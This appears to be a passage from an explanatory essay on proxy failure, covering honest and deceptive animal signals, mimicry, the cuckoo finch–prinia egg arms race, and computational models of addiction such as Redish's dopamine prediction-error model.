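A signal can also stay honest because it is dangerous to fake, even if sending it takes no effort. Magnus Enquist modelled this in 1985 with weak and strong animals that compete for a resource. Before any fight, each animal signals either "weak" or "strong". A weak animal that claims to be strong can scare off other weak animals, but it risks a fight with a strong one. If the expected harm from that fight outweighs the gain from bluffing, weak animals do best to be honest.

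Some invented numbers show how this depends on the population. Suppose a bluff gains a weak animal 2 when it meets another weak animal and costs it 10 when it meets a strong one. If a share p of opponents are strong, bluffing pays when

2(1 − p) > 10p

So bluffing is worthwhile only if fewer than one in six opponents is strong. If weak animals evolve a way to escape fights with less injury, so that a caught bluffer loses only 2, bluffing is worthwhile whenever fewer than half of opponents are strong. An agent can therefore hack the punishment as well as the signal. Penn and Számadó point out that punishment does not support the handicap principle, because honest animals don't have to waste anything.

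### Feathers, claws and gifts

Many red, orange and yellow feathers are coloured by carotenoids, pigments that birds have to get from food. Biologists long treated carotenoid colour as a textbook example of an honest signal. *Carotenoid metabolism strengthens the link between feather coloration and individual quality* (Weaver and colleagues, 2018), a meta-analysis of published studies, found that colour was related to some measures of a bird's quality but not to others. The relationships came from species that chemically convert the pigments before putting them in their feathers, not from species that use them as eaten. Weaver and colleagues think this is because conversion depends on how well a bird's cells are working. If they are right, the colour is closer to an index of health than to a display of how much scarce pigment the bird has obtained.

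Birds can also look more colourful without more pigment. McCoy, Haig and others found in 2021 that male and female *Ramphocelus* tanagers have similar carotenoids, but the males' feathers have microscopic structures that deepen the colour. The team suggested that these structures need not reflect quality. That would make them a hack, though a fairly harmless one if all males share it equally.

Fiddler crabs provide a clearer case of deception. A male has one enormous claw, which he waves to attract females and uses to fight rivals. Backwell and colleagues (2000), in *Dishonest signalling in a fiddler crab*, studied males that had lost this claw and grown another. The new claw is lighter and a poorer weapon, but females did not seem to discriminate against it, and rivals had trouble recognising it without a fight. Such males were a large minority in some populations, which is hard to reconcile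 with the idea that cheats must be rare. But most males had their original claws, so a large claw still gave some information about strength.

In the nursery-web spider *Pisaura mirabilis*, males court females with an insect wrapped in silk, but some males wrap something inedible instead. In *Worthless donations*, Albo and colleagues (2011) compared males that offered a protein-enriched fly, an ordinary fly, a worthless item or nothing. Males with worthless gifts mated about as often as males with real food, and males with no gift did worse. The silk hides the contents, so a female cannot easily reject a false gift at the start. However, females ended matings sooner when the gift was worthless, and shorter matings transfer less sperm. This response reduces what a cheat gains, which is one way to keep a signal honest, but here it did not make cheating worse than bringing nothing.

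## How do exaggerated signals and mimics exploit a receiver?

A male spider with a worthless gift cheats a female of his own species, but receivers also respond to things outside any exchange within a species. In 1983 the biologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported that male jewel beetles in Western Australia were trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The females are large, brown and shiny, with a dimpled surface, and the bottles were also brown and shiny, with small bumps near the base. When Gwynne and Rentz set out four bottles, males landed on two of them within half an hour. The males stayed until someone pulled them off, and ants attacked one as he tried to mate.

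A supernormal stimulus is an exaggerated or artificial object that draws a stronger response than the natural object for which the response evolved. Gwynne and Rentz thought the bottles were an example. But they did not offer males a choice between a bottle and a female, so their observations show that males mistook bottles for females, but not whether males preferred the bottles.

### Gull chicks and the red patch

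Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the modern study of animal behaviour, ran the best-known experiments on supernormal stimuli. Herring gull chicks peck at a red patch on the parent's yellow bill, and the parent then brings up food. In 1947 Tinbergen showed chicks model heads with patches of different colours. Textbooks report that the chicks pecked most at red.

In Tinbergen's original data, a black patch drew more pecks than a red one. He later blamed his method. He had shown the chicks the natural, red-patched head more often than the others, so they may have grown used to it. The biologist Carel ten Cate compared Tinbergen's successive accounts of the study. According to his abstract (reproduced in Machteld, 2013), their descriptions of the method and results drifted away from the original data. A news report in *Nature*, quoted in *Taking science on faith* (2009), compared the study to an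 anecdote that grew with each telling. But Tinbergen seems to have been right about the colour. When ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, repeated the experiment and corrected the flaw in his method, chicks preferred red.

The supernormal stimulus came from later work by Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck, who reported in 1950 that chicks pecked more at a long, thin red rod with three white bands near the tip than at a realistic head. This result led Hailman to include an extremely long, thin bill among the models he tested on another species in *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks*. It is still unclear why the rod works so well. Tinbergen and Perdeck suggested that it resembles the bill as a crouching chick first sees it, but chicks may also peck at thin, red or striped things because they look like food.

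Adult gulls respond to the red spot too. In *Families on the spot* (2009), researchers took a group of yellow-legged gull pairs and enlarged the spot on one bird in each. The partners doubled their feeding effort, although the larger spot had not made the altered birds better parents.

### Why a rule overshoots

A receiver's rule only has to work on the things the receiver or its ancestors met. Suppose that in a beetle's normal surroundings, larger, browner and shinier objects are always more likely to be females. A rule of "the larger, browner and shinier, the better" then works as well as a more exact rule with an upper limit, and it may be simpler to build. Selection cannot correct the rule's errors about objects that are larger, browner or shinier than any the beetles meet. Biologists call a preference "open-ended" if they find no upper limit to it within the range they have tested.

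Learning can produce a similar error, which psychologists call peak shift. In 1959 H. M. Hanson trained pigeons to peck at a key when it was lit at a wavelength of 550 nanometres, and not when the wavelength was slightly longer. The pigeons then pecked most at about 540 nanometres, a colour that had never earned them food. One explanation is that the training creates two overlapping tendencies, one to respond near the rewarded stimulus and one to hold back near the unrewarded stimulus. In an invented example, an animal gets food at size 10 and nothing at size 8:

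response to size x = e^(−(x − 10)²/8) − ½e^(−(x − 8)²/8)

The first term is highest at 10, but the second term still suppresses the response there. This suppression fades as x moves further from 8, so the total response is highest at about 10.6. At size 14, the response is less than a fifth of its peak. Peak shift therefore explains a preference for moderate exaggeration, while an open-ended preference could favour much greater exaggeration. Drugs and engineered foods may exploit human responses in a related way.

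### Preferences older than the signal

A signaller gains when it happens to produce something that receivers already respond to. Biologists call this sensory exploitation. It reverses the usual account of a proxy, in which the regulator adopts a measure because it is informative and agents later corrupt it.

Male swordtail fish have a long extension of the tail fin, called a sword, which males of the related platyfish lack. In 1990 Alexandra Basolo attached artificial swords to male platyfish and found that females preferred these males. This suggests that the preference existed before swords did, although platyfish ancestors may have had swords and lost them. Basolo later found the same preference in a more distant relative that also lacks swords, which makes such a loss less likely.

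Female swordtails may prefer males with a greater total length, rather than the sword itself. In 1998 Gil Rosenthal and Christopher Evans showed females video animations of males. The females preferred a male with a sword to one without, but this preference disappeared when the swordless male was enlarged to the same total length. If females use length as a sign of body size, a sword makes a male look longer using fewer resources than growing a larger body would, which makes it a hack of an existing proxy.

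Michael Ryan and his colleagues found a similar pattern in the túngara frog of Central America. Males make a whining call and can add short notes, called chucks, at the end. Females prefer calls with chucks. Males of a related South American species do not make chucks, yet the females preferred their own males' calls when researchers added túngara chucks. This suggests that the preference is older than the chucks, but that inference depends on reconstructing the ancestors of a small group of living species, so finding different preferences in another species could weaken it.

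A preference that began as an accident can become useful. Larger male túngara frogs make deeper chucks and tend to fertilise more of a female's eggs, so a female who prefers deep chucks may now benefit from a bias that once gave her no useful information. Chucks also attract another receiver, the frog-eating bat, which uses them to find prey.

### How well these cases fit extremal Goodhart

The beetle and gull chick cases resemble extremal Goodhart, in which a proxy works over a normal range and fails beyond it. Choosing the largest shiny brown object works well for a male beetle until some of those objects are bottles rather than beetles.

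The match is weaker in two respects. The beetles misjudged a changed world, but their choices did not produce the bottles or make them more common, so selection on the proxy did not make the proxy worse. Extremal Goodhart also assumes that the proxy was informative to begin with. If females liked swords or chucks before any male had them, there was no relation between the signal and male quality to break down.

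Sensory exploitation becomes a case of proxy failure only when the receiver's response changes later signals. Female swordtails choose males with longer swords, so those males leave more sons and swords get longer over generations. A beetle's preference for a bottle doesn't qualify, because it cannot change the bottle.

### Models, mimics and receivers

Deceptive mimicry involves three parties. The model produces a signal worth responding to, the mimic copies it, and the receiver responds to both.

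In many North American fireflies of the genus *Photinus*, a flying male flashes in a pattern typical of his species, a female on the ground answers after a particular delay, and he flies down to her. Predatory females of another genus, *Photuris*, give the same answer and eat the males that come. The *Photinus* male is the receiver, females of his own species are the models, and the *Photuris* female is the mimic. James Lloyd reported in 1975 that one *Photuris* female could copy the answers of several species, and that these predators seldom answered more than ten males without catching one.

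Mimicry does not require behavior. Barnyard grass is a weed of rice fields, which farmers have weeded by hand for centuries. They pull up seedlings that do not look like rice, so they have unintentionally bred barnyard grass that does. In a 2019 genomic study, Chu-Yu Ye and colleagues estimated that this rice-like form arose in China's Yangtze region about a thousand years ago. The receiver does not have to use sight. A weed of flax fields evolved seeds that look different from flax seeds but travel about as far when farmers winnow the harvest.

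Farmers in parts of India also tried changing the model by planting rice with purple leaves, so that green wild rice would stand out. After some years much of the wild rice was purple too, because it had crossed with the crop and weeders kept removing the green plants.

### How many mimics can a signal bear?

The more common a mimic becomes, the less a receiver gains by trusting the signal. Suppose that a share m of signals come from mimics. Responding to a real signal gains the receiver b, responding to a mimic costs it c, and ignoring a signal brings nothing. It should respond only if

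b(1 − m) > cm, which means m < b/(b + c)

| Gain from a real signal | Loss from a mimic | Largest tolerable share of mimics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 4 | 20% |
| 1 | 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 99 | 1% |

A male firefly who responds to an answer stands to gain one mating and lose all his later ones. If he could expect nine more, he should respond only while fewer than 10% of answers come from hunters. An old male with one mating left to lose can accept up to 50%. These figures assume that the hunter always catches him. If she catches only one male in ten, the average loss for the male expecting nine more matings falls to 0.9, and he can accept up to about 53%. So a mimic that rarely catches its target can be far more common than one that always does before receivers do better to ignore the signal.

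Most receivers can also inspect a signal before they respond. Suppose the firefly detects a share d of mimics but wrongly rejects a share e of real females. He should then respond to the answers that pass his test if

b(1 − m)(1 − e) > cm(1 − d)

With b = 1, c = 9, d = 0.8 and e = 0.1, he can tolerate mimics up to a third of all signals. A stricter test that catches 90% of mimics but rejects half of real females raises that limit only to 36%. When mimics make up 10% of signals, the stricter test yields an average gain of 0.36 per signal, compared with 0.63 for the first test. The stricter test is better only when mimics exceed about 31% of signals.

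A mimic's success usually falls as it spreads, because receivers then do better by ignoring the signal or testing it more strictly, and either response leaves each mimic with fewer victims. But this happens only if receivers can adjust, through learning or evolution, and have a better option than responding as before. A male firefly that ignored every answering flash would avoid the predators that mimic females, but he would never mate.

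### Fifty years of eggs

Direct evidence of such adjustment over time is rare. Some of the best comes from farmland near Choma in southern Zambia, where the cuckoo finch lays its eggs in the nests of small warblers, most often the tawny-flanked prinia. The parasite's chick usually outcompetes the host's chicks, which starve, so a prinia gains a great deal by throwing out a foreign egg. The prinia is the receiver, and its own egg is the model. The prinia uses an egg's appearance as a proxy for whether the egg is its own.

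Each female prinia lays one type of egg throughout her life, but different females lay white, blue, red or olive-green eggs with many kinds of markings, which serve as signatures. A cuckoo finch does not choose a nest where her egg will match, so a match depends on chance. A host with a rare type of egg is therefore likely to notice the foreign egg. If that type becomes common, parasites whose eggs match it do better and the type loses its advantage.

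*How to evade a coevolving brood parasite* explains that a host can respond to parasitic eggs that mimic its own more closely by judging eggs more finely or by changing how its own eggs look. A prinia can do both, whereas with banknotes, shopkeepers check for forgeries and the central bank changes the design.

Spottiswoode and Stevens (2012), in *Host-Parasite Arms Races and Rapid Changes in Bird Egg Appearance*, compared eggs from 2007 to 2009 with older eggs from the same area, mostly from the 1970s and 1980s. They measured the colour of 432 prinia eggs and 88 cuckoo finch eggs and used a model of bird vision to estimate how different the eggs would look to a bird. After correction for the number of eggs, the range of colours had nearly quadrupled in both species. Olive-green prinia eggs had become much more common, and the most common colour of cuckoo finch eggs had changed from red to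 blue.

If each side was responding to the other, parasites should match the hosts of their own time best, and they did. Older prinia eggs were closer in colour to older cuckoo finch eggs than to recent ones. Recent prinia eggs were also closer to recent cuckoo finch eggs than to older ones, but by a small margin that often vanished when the samples were made equal in size. The match between contemporaries was worse in the recent sample, which suggests that the hosts had moved ahead on colour. For markings, the parasite appeared to have gained on some features and lost on others.

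On another measure, pattern complexity, cuckoo finches and their prinia hosts have roughly kept pace. Dixit, Lund and colleagues (2023), in *Chase-away evolution maintains imperfect mimicry in a brood parasite–host system*, measured the pattern complexity of 414 prinia eggs and 162 cuckoo finch eggs laid between 1970 and 2020. Prinia eggs have more complex patterns, and prinias are more likely to reject an egg whose complexity differs from their own. A cuckoo finch egg therefore has to be more complex to mimic a prinia egg better, and a prinia egg has to be more complex to stand out from the mimics. Complexity rose over the period, but the mimicry did not detectably improve. A statistical classifier using complexity alone assigned 72% of the older eggs to the right species and 70% of the recent ones.

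In the best estimates, complexity rises faster in the parasite than in the host. The difference could be due to chance, but the data are compatible with a modest improvement in the forgeries, so I would not read this as proof of an exact stalemate.

Both studies are also correlational, because they had no parasite-free population of prinias to compare. Fading could have distorted some colours in the museum eggs, but it would not turn red eggs blue or add markings. Predators are unlikely to have caused the changes in the eggs, since the main predators are snakes, which find eggs mostly by smell and heat.

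In treadmill terms, new colours are elaboration and more complex markings are closer to escalation. This evidence is stronger than that from the hormone genes of early pregnancy, because it covers both sides and includes the link between proxy and goal. It still does not show separate rounds in which a forgery improved and the hosts then responded. The race also need not go steadily in one direction. Spottiswoode and Stevens found almost no eggs of average colour in either period, and suggest that prinias may return to average colours once the parasites have followed them to the extremes. The system would then cycle through old signatures, with no lasting progress by either side.

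### The egg that the parasite cannot forge

Genetic work on the same birds suggests why the cuckoo finch has not copied the olive-green egg. Spottiswoode, Tong and colleagues (2022), in *Genetic architecture facilitates then constrains adaptation in a host–parasite coevolutionary arms race*, analysed DNA from 196 cuckoo finches from 141 nests. Daughters inherit egg type from their mothers alone, almost certainly through the W chromosome, which only female birds carry. This helps a parasite with several host species, because a female can mate with a male raised by any host and still pass on to her daughters the egg type that mimics her own host's eggs.

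The disadvantage of maternal inheritance is that separate female lines cannot combine their egg-colour genes. One line of the cuckoo finches that parasitise prinias lays blue or white eggs, and another lays red or white eggs. An olive-green egg needs both the blue and the red pigment. Prinias apparently inherit egg colour from both parents, so they can produce olive-green eggs by crossing, as the geneticist Reginald Punnett did with chickens. The cuckoo finch probably has to wait for suitable mutations within a single line. Spottiswoode and colleagues have not identified the genes for egg colour, so this explanation is likely but not demonstrated. Common cuckoos also use maternal genes for egg colour, according to AlphaGalileo's *Cuckoos*, a press release on a 2025 paper in *Science*.

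The parasite may lag partly because it started evolving patterned eggs later than its host. *Visual complexity of egg patterns predicts egg rejection according to Weber's law* points out that the cuckoo finch's closest relatives lay plain white eggs, whereas the prinia's relatives lay patterned ones. Either way, the speed of a treadmill depends on which hacks the agents can produce, and a regulator gains most by switching to a signal that they cannot easily match.

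The form of a signature matters as well as its novelty. In *Categorical identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism*, Dixit, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed foreign eggs in the nests of four host species. Prinia eggs vary continuously, but the eggs of another host, the zitting cisticola, fall into six distinct types. Cisticolas rejected 51 of 52 foreign eggs of a different type and accepted 35 of 38 of the same type. A cisticola rejected an egg of its own in only one of the 90 trials. From its measurements, the team estimated that cisticolas would accept about 15% of real parasite eggs and prinias about 35%.

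A stricter test usually catches more forgeries but also causes more false alarms, as in the firefly example. The cisticolas made fewer mistakes of both kinds because distinct types leave few eggs near the boundary. But a parasite egg of their own type can still fool them, and the parasite has fewer targets to match with six types than with a continuous range.

### Cheats and outsiders

A rice-like weed is an agent in John and colleagues' sense because weeding determines which weeds reproduce, even though the farmer only wants to grow rice. A beer bottle is not, since the beetles' choices neither reward nor select it. Outsiders like the weed can therefore cause proxy failure in the full sense, and a regulator may be selecting agents without knowing it.

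A mimic from another species poses a different problem from a member of the same species that exaggerates. A male fiddler crab with a weak regrown claw exaggerates his strength, and a female who chooses him has misjudged his quality, but he can still father her offspring. A cuckoo finch egg has no value to a prinia, however closely it resembles her own. Female crabs could still rank males correctly if every male exaggerated equally. But if every cuckoo finch egg matched the prinia's own perfectly, she could do no better than guess which to reject.

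Differences in how hard a signal is to produce keep insiders honest, but they may not stop outsiders. A *Photuris* female may find it no harder to flash than a *Photinus* female does, and she gets a meal from it instead of a mate. A signal that identifies the sender, such as an egg signature, is a better defence against outsiders than one that is only hard to produce. In some systems, such as the commercial exploitation of journal metrics, both insiders and outsiders cheat.

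Outsiders give honest agents a reason to help the regulator. If male fireflies become wary, genuine females lose mates, so both sexes benefit from a signal that predators cannot copy. Insiders who exaggerate have the opposite interest, because a clearer signal would expose them. The prinia is the simplest case of shared interest, because the same bird lays the genuine egg and has to recognise it.

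## Is addiction a proxy failure inside the brain?

In the examples so far, the receiver was a whole animal responding to something outside it. John and colleagues argue that proxy failure can also occur within a single brain, and that addiction is an example. As far as they know, nobody had described a neural process as proxy failure before.

The goal in their account is the person's well-being, although they say biological fitness would work equally well. The regulator is the brain's system for prioritising behaviour, a circuit that links the prefrontal cortex with deeper structures called the basal ganglia and the thalamus. The agents are neural representations of actions and stimuli, which compete for attention, energy and time. The proxy is the dopamine signal, along with the connection strengths between neurons, which dopamine helps to set.

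Dopamine works more like an estimate of value than the "pleasure chemical" people often call it. A burst of dopamine after an unexpectedly good result strengthens the connections behind whatever the animal just did, making the animal more likely to do it again. Many addictive drugs raise dopamine directly. Cocaine, for example, stops neurons from reabsorbing it. Taking cocaine therefore strengthens the connections behind taking cocaine, regardless of how the drug affects the person's health.

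Addiction fits the definition of proxy failure better than the example of beetles and beer bottles, because each dose makes another dose more likely. Drugs then produce a growing share of a person's dopamine signals, which makes those signals a worse guide to well-being.

The mapping doesn't explain why the brain fails to correct its mistake, though. Someone who expects too much of a restaurant is usually disappointed and stops going, but someone with an addiction keeps taking the drug.

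### Reward prediction error

Around 1990, Wolfram Schultz and his team recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys. The neurons fired in a burst when a monkey received an unexpected reward, such as fruit juice. Once a cue reliably came before the juice, they fired in response to the cue instead of the juice. If the expected juice did not arrive, they briefly stopped firing.

In 1996, Read Montague and colleagues pointed out that this pattern matches the error signal in temporal-difference learning, a method from computer science in which a program learns by trial and error. The signal, called the reward prediction error, is the difference between what the learner gets and what it expected:

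δ = γᵈ[R + V(next)] − V(now)

V(now) is the learned value of the present situation, R is the reward on entering the next one, and V(next) is the learned value of that next situation. The factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the value of a reward that arrives after a delay d. The learner then corrects its estimate by a fraction of the error, where η is the learning rate:

V(now) ← V(now) + ηδ

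Suppose a cue comes before a drink worth 1, the learning rate is 0.1, and we ignore the delay. The first drink produces an error of 1, so the cue's value rises from 0 to 0.1. The second produces an error of 0.9, and the value rises to 0.19. As the value approaches 1, the error approaches zero and learning stops, even though the animal still gets its drink.

### An error that learning cannot cancel

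Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, worked out what would happen if a drug produced part of this signal chemically. He changed the error to

δ = max{γᵈ[R + V(next)] − V(now) + D, D}

where D is the surge of dopamine from the drug. The second term in the braces is a floor. However high the learned value becomes, the error never falls below D.

The table compares the drink, which gives a reward of 1, with two invented drugs that give the same reward plus a surge of 0.5. With the first drug, the brain treats the surge as extra reward that it can learn to expect. The second drug follows Redish's formula.

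| Number of uses | Drink | Drug, surge treated as extra reward | Drug, surge that learning cannot cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 1.49 | 2.98 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 5.48 |

Extra dopamine alone doesn't make the drug's value rise without limit. If the brain could learn to expect the surge, the value would settle at 1.5. With the floor, it keeps rising by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 per use. After 10 uses, the value is still the same with or without the floor, so Redish's distinctive claim concerns experienced users.

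The model also allows for addicts responding to prices. Drug use generally falls when drugs cost more, although less steeply than the use of other rewards. This conflicts with an older view of addiction as pure compulsion, which Holton and Berridge (2014) illustrate with an alcoholic, quoted or perhaps invented by William James, who said he would walk in front of a firing cannon to reach a keg of rum. In Redish's simulations, a rise in cost reduced drug use about half as steeply as it reduced the pursuit of natural rewards. A fixed cost matters less as the drug's learned value grows, so experienced users should respond less to price. For the same reason, paying people to abstain should work best early on.

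Redish thought it highly unlikely that value really grows without limit. He also simulated a version in which each dose made all later rewards and drugs 1% less effective. This version behaved similarly, but its values stayed finite. In the example above, the floor would then add at most 5 to the drug's value, however long the person used it.

### Testing the model

The formula predicts that an experienced user should have two surges of dopamine, one at the cue and one at the drug. Experiments with rats have found both, but *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (Redish, 2021) reports that they occur in different parts of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation. The model has a single error signal, so it does not explain this separation.

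A riskier prediction concerned blocking. If an animal has learned that a light predicts food, and a researcher then presents the light and a tone together before the food, the animal learns little about the tone because the light already predicts the food and there is no error to learn from. A drug that always produces an error should prevent blocking, because the animal would keep learning about any cue that came before the drug.

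Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007) tested this with cocaine in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*, and blocking still occurred. Marks and colleagues (2010) trained rats to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. Under Redish's formula, the remaining lever should have kept gaining value, since even a small dose produces a positive error, but the rats' behaviour did not fit this prediction either.

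The model did better in a study of nicotine. Most people and animals that take drugs do not lose control of their use, so Jaffe, Pham and colleagues looked for differences between individual rats in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor* (2014). All the rats showed blocking with food. Most also showed it with nicotine, but the rats that responded most strongly to nicotine did not, as Redish had predicted.

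These results show that the model fails as a general account of how drugs affect learning, though it may still describe a vulnerable minority. This narrower version is harder to refute, because anyone can attribute a failed prediction to having tested the wrong animals. A fair test would first identify the vulnerable animals by some other measure, such as whether they will cross an electrified floor to get cocaine. A minority of rats will, but when Redish wrote his 2021 review nobody knew whether those rats also lacked blocking.

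Gambling poses a different problem because a slot machine delivers no drug, so D should be zero. *Disordered gambling* points out that Redish's model implies that drugs have a unique power to cause addiction, and that tests of the model in humans have given equivocal results. Redish and others later proposed a separate model for gambling, in which a win raises the value of a situation, while a loss leads the gambler to conclude that it was a different kind of situation. A gambler who reasons this way can lose repeatedly without learning that the machine is a bad bet.

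Redish, Jensen and Johnson later treated addiction as the result of many possible faults in decision-making (*Addiction as vulnerabilities in the decision process*, 2008). One such fault occurs when a drug raises dopamine directly. A teenager who smokes because he wrongly thinks it will make him attractive has a different fault, and his dopamine system may be working normally. Proxy failure may therefore explain only some routes into addiction.

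### Habit and deliberation

Redish's 2004 model gives each situation one learned value, but many addicts sincerely want to stop and still take the drug. Rats can also seem to value a drug in two ways. When each reward requires more lever presses than the last, rats work harder for cocaine than for saccharin. But when Serge Ahmed's laboratory let rats choose between levers for cocaine and saccharin, they reliably chose saccharin. Redish suggests that the first test mainly engages habit and the second deliberation.

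Experimenters can distinguish planning from habit by making a reward unpleasant. If a rat has learned to press a lever for cheese, they can pair cheese with a chemical that causes nausea. A rat that plans ahead then stops pressing because it expects cheese it no longer wants, while a rat acting from habit continues because it has learned only that pressing is worthwhile. Long training makes habitual pressing more likely, and several studies suggest that cocaine, amphetamine and alcohol do too.

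The anatomy of the striatum, the main input region of the basal ganglia, suggests how the two kinds of value might diverge. Its lower, ventral part is more involved in motivation and broad goals, and its upper, dorsal part in habits. The connections between the striatum and the dopamine neurons form a spiral in which each region can influence the dopamine that reaches the next region up. Signals can therefore pass step by step from the goal systems to the habit systems.

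Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin built a model on this circuit in 2013. They arranged decisions in a hierarchy, from abstract choices such as whether to seek a drug down to detailed actions. Each level learns its values partly from the level above. With natural rewards, the levels come to agree. With a drug, each step down the hierarchy adds the drug's dopamine surge again, so that, in simplified form,

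V(lower level) = V(level above) + D

Suppose a person deliberately judges the drug to have a benefit of 3 and a harm of 5, for a total of −2. If D is 1, the next four levels down have values of −1, 0, 1 and 2. The person can correctly believe that the drug is harmful while the habits at the bottom favour taking it. The model also allows for blocking, because the error at each level disappears once that level's value exceeds the value above it by D.

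Addiction is a difficult case for the proxy cascade, which relies on control from the top. In Keramati and Gutkin's hierarchy, the drug's value is correct at the top level, and the errors grow on the way down. A correct value at the top does not protect the lower levels if the signal that carries it down is corrupted. John and colleagues list conscious control as a constraint, and they might answer that it limits addiction in most people. But that control has to override the habits directly, because correct values at the top do not correct the habits.

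Habit cannot fully explain addiction either. As Redish notes, an addict who robs a shop to pay for drugs is planning how to get them, not carrying out a well-practised routine.

### Wanting without liking

The psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge offer a different explanation, called incentive sensitisation, which distinguishes wanting something from liking it. In experiments that Redish describes, Berridge and Robinson measured rats' facial expressions of pleasure and disgust. Changing the rats' dopamine affected how strongly they sought a reward but not how much they seemed to enjoy it. Changing their opioid signals did affect how much they seemed to enjoy it. On this theory, repeated drug use makes the wanting system oversensitive, so an addict can crave a drug more and more without enjoying it more.

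Both theories involve dopamine, but they differ on what goes wrong. In Redish's 2004 model, the learning system works normally but receives a false signal. In incentive sensitisation, the drug changes the system that responds to signals, so a person may also respond more strongly to cues unrelated to the drug.

*Repeated Cocaine Exposure Facilitates the Expression of Incentive Motivation* reports evidence of this wider effect. Rats first learned that a cue signalled a reward. The researchers then gave some of them cocaine, followed by a period without the drug. Afterwards, only the rats that had received cocaine pressed a lever more when the cue appeared. The experiment used only 24 rats, in conditions the researchers chose because normal rats would respond little to the cue. Still, cocaine made rats respond more strongly to a cue they had learned before receiving the drug, which Redish's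 formula alone would not predict. Redish noted that his model could include sensitisation if D changed with experience, but this would alter only the response to the drug.

Other evidence goes against the idea that drugs simply increase learning from reward. *Computational modelling reveals contrasting effects on reinforcement learning and cognitive flexibility* found that people with stimulant use disorder learned less from positive feedback and more from negative feedback than healthy people did, and tended to keep choosing the same stimulus. The feedback was not a drug, so the study did not directly test Redish's formula, but it suggests that long-term users may keep taking drugs for reasons other than overestimating the reward.

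Neuroscientists also disagree about whether dopamine signals a prediction error. Huijeong Jeong and colleagues argued in 2022 that dopamine release in mice better fits a process that works backwards from a reward to its likely cause. Lechen Qian and colleagues replied in 2025 that a prediction-error model could explain their own mouse data if it represented the animal's situation correctly. In *Rethinking computational models of addiction*, Manu (2025) calls for models that take more account of context and psychology. Redish's formula depends on how the prediction-error dispute ends, but John and colleagues' mapping requires only that dopamine guides which behaviours get priority and that drugs can raise dopamine without a matching benefit.

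### Whose goal fails?

In 1988, the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy proposed that addiction can be rational. In their model, using a drug now makes later use more valuable, and the user takes this into account. The user continues if the benefits still seem to outweigh the drawbacks. On this view, nothing has failed, because the behaviour reflects what the person prefers.

John and colleagues object that this rules out proxy failure by assumption. If whatever people do counts as what they want, the brain's priorities cannot depart from the person's goals. But their own account assumes that a person has goals other than those visible in behaviour. That is plausible for an addict who repeatedly tries to quit, but harder to defend for someone who drinks heavily and says he is content.

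Preferences can also reverse over time. Becker and Murphy assumed that people discount the future at a constant rate, but in experiments people and animals discount more steeply over short delays. A common formula divides a reward A by one plus the delay d multiplied by a constant k:

value = A / (1 + kd)

With k = 1, a reward of 4 due in ten days is worth 0.36 now, and a reward of 10 due three days after that is worth 0.71. Once the smaller reward is available immediately, it is worth 4 and the larger one only 2.5. A smoker can therefore intend to quit next week and, when next week comes, light another cigarette. Both preferences are the smoker's own, so calling the cigarette a failure requires giving more weight to the earlier, calmer judgement.

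Two commentaries on John and colleagues' paper discuss the choice of goal. In one, the philosopher Tuomas Pernu points out that in addiction the dopamine system succeeds. It reinforces what raises dopamine, as it always has, and only the person who depends on it does badly. This does not refute John and colleagues, who accept that failure is relative to a goal, but it means that "failure" here describes a mismatch between the dopamine system and the person, not a breakdown in the system.

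The psychiatrist George Ainslie argues that inner proxies can become goals in their own right. Someone might take up running to stay healthy and come to love the running itself. If she later runs with an injury, she is neglecting her original goal, but health may no longer be her only reason to run. Calling this proxy failure would treat a change in what she values as a mistake. Some drug use raises the same question of whether a proxy has failed or the person's values have changed, and researchers cannot answer it from brain recordings.

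### Is tolerance a treadmill?

Drug users often need larger doses over time. The drug raises dopamine, the brain becomes less sensitive to it, the user takes more, and the brain adjusts again. This escalation resembles a proxy treadmill, but a treadmill also requires the regulator to respond to the weakening link between proxy and goal. The brain seems to adjust to the size of the signal, whether or not the signal is misleading.

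Suppose a drug produces a signal of 3 and a good meal a signal of 1, and the brain then halves its sensitivity to both, so the signals become 1.5 and 0.5. If the user doubles the dose, the drug's signal returns to 3, but the meal's stays at 0.5. The drug's signal is now six times the meal's, up from three times at the start. In the earlier examples, the peahen and the employer raised a standard to restore some information, but the brain's adjustment makes the comparison worse once the user raises the dose. John and colleagues likewise say that other activities lose value as tolerance grows.

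Some tolerance does depend on learning. Siegel and Ramos, in *Applying Laboratory Research*, describe how cues that regularly come before a drug contribute to tolerance and withdrawal. The body learns to prepare for the drug in response to these cues, so the usual dose can be more dangerous in unfamiliar surroundings. This learned response is closer to a countermove because it adapts to the user's history. But it opposes the drug's effects on the body and does not help the brain tell good actions from harmful ones.

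Tolerance therefore seems to be a standing reaction that can drive escalation without being a treadmill. One early model treats a rat's cocaine use as an attempt to keep the drug at a fixed level, so the rat presses less often when each dose is larger. This model explains steady use fairly well, but a later one had to add learning to explain what happens when rats get more access to the drug. Sensitivity, learning and the preferred level of the drug may all change during addiction, but these changes don't require the brain to have detected that dopamine is a poor guide.

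### Goods that exploit reward learning

A treadmill is easier to find among the people who make addictive products than inside the brain. Sacco (2024), in *It's the biology, stupid! Proxy failures in economic decision making*, argues that modern economies produce and market "super-addictive" goods on an unprecedented scale. In his view, the brain's system for estimating value evolved where resources were scarce, so it has poor defences against products that can repeatedly raise dopamine. He thinks the many economists who regard such goods as a legitimate response to demand are confusing what people pursue with what keeps them healthy.

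Sacco's commentary proposes a mechanism but reports no measurements, so it does not show how much of modern consumption works this way. He also disagrees with John and colleagues about how the brain chooses. They argue that any consistent ranking of options implies a single scale, while he describes a brain that balances many needs at once and adjusts its targets as conditions change. The two views can be compatible if many needs feed into one final ranking. If the brain instead has several partly independent controls, it would be harder for any one product to exploit.

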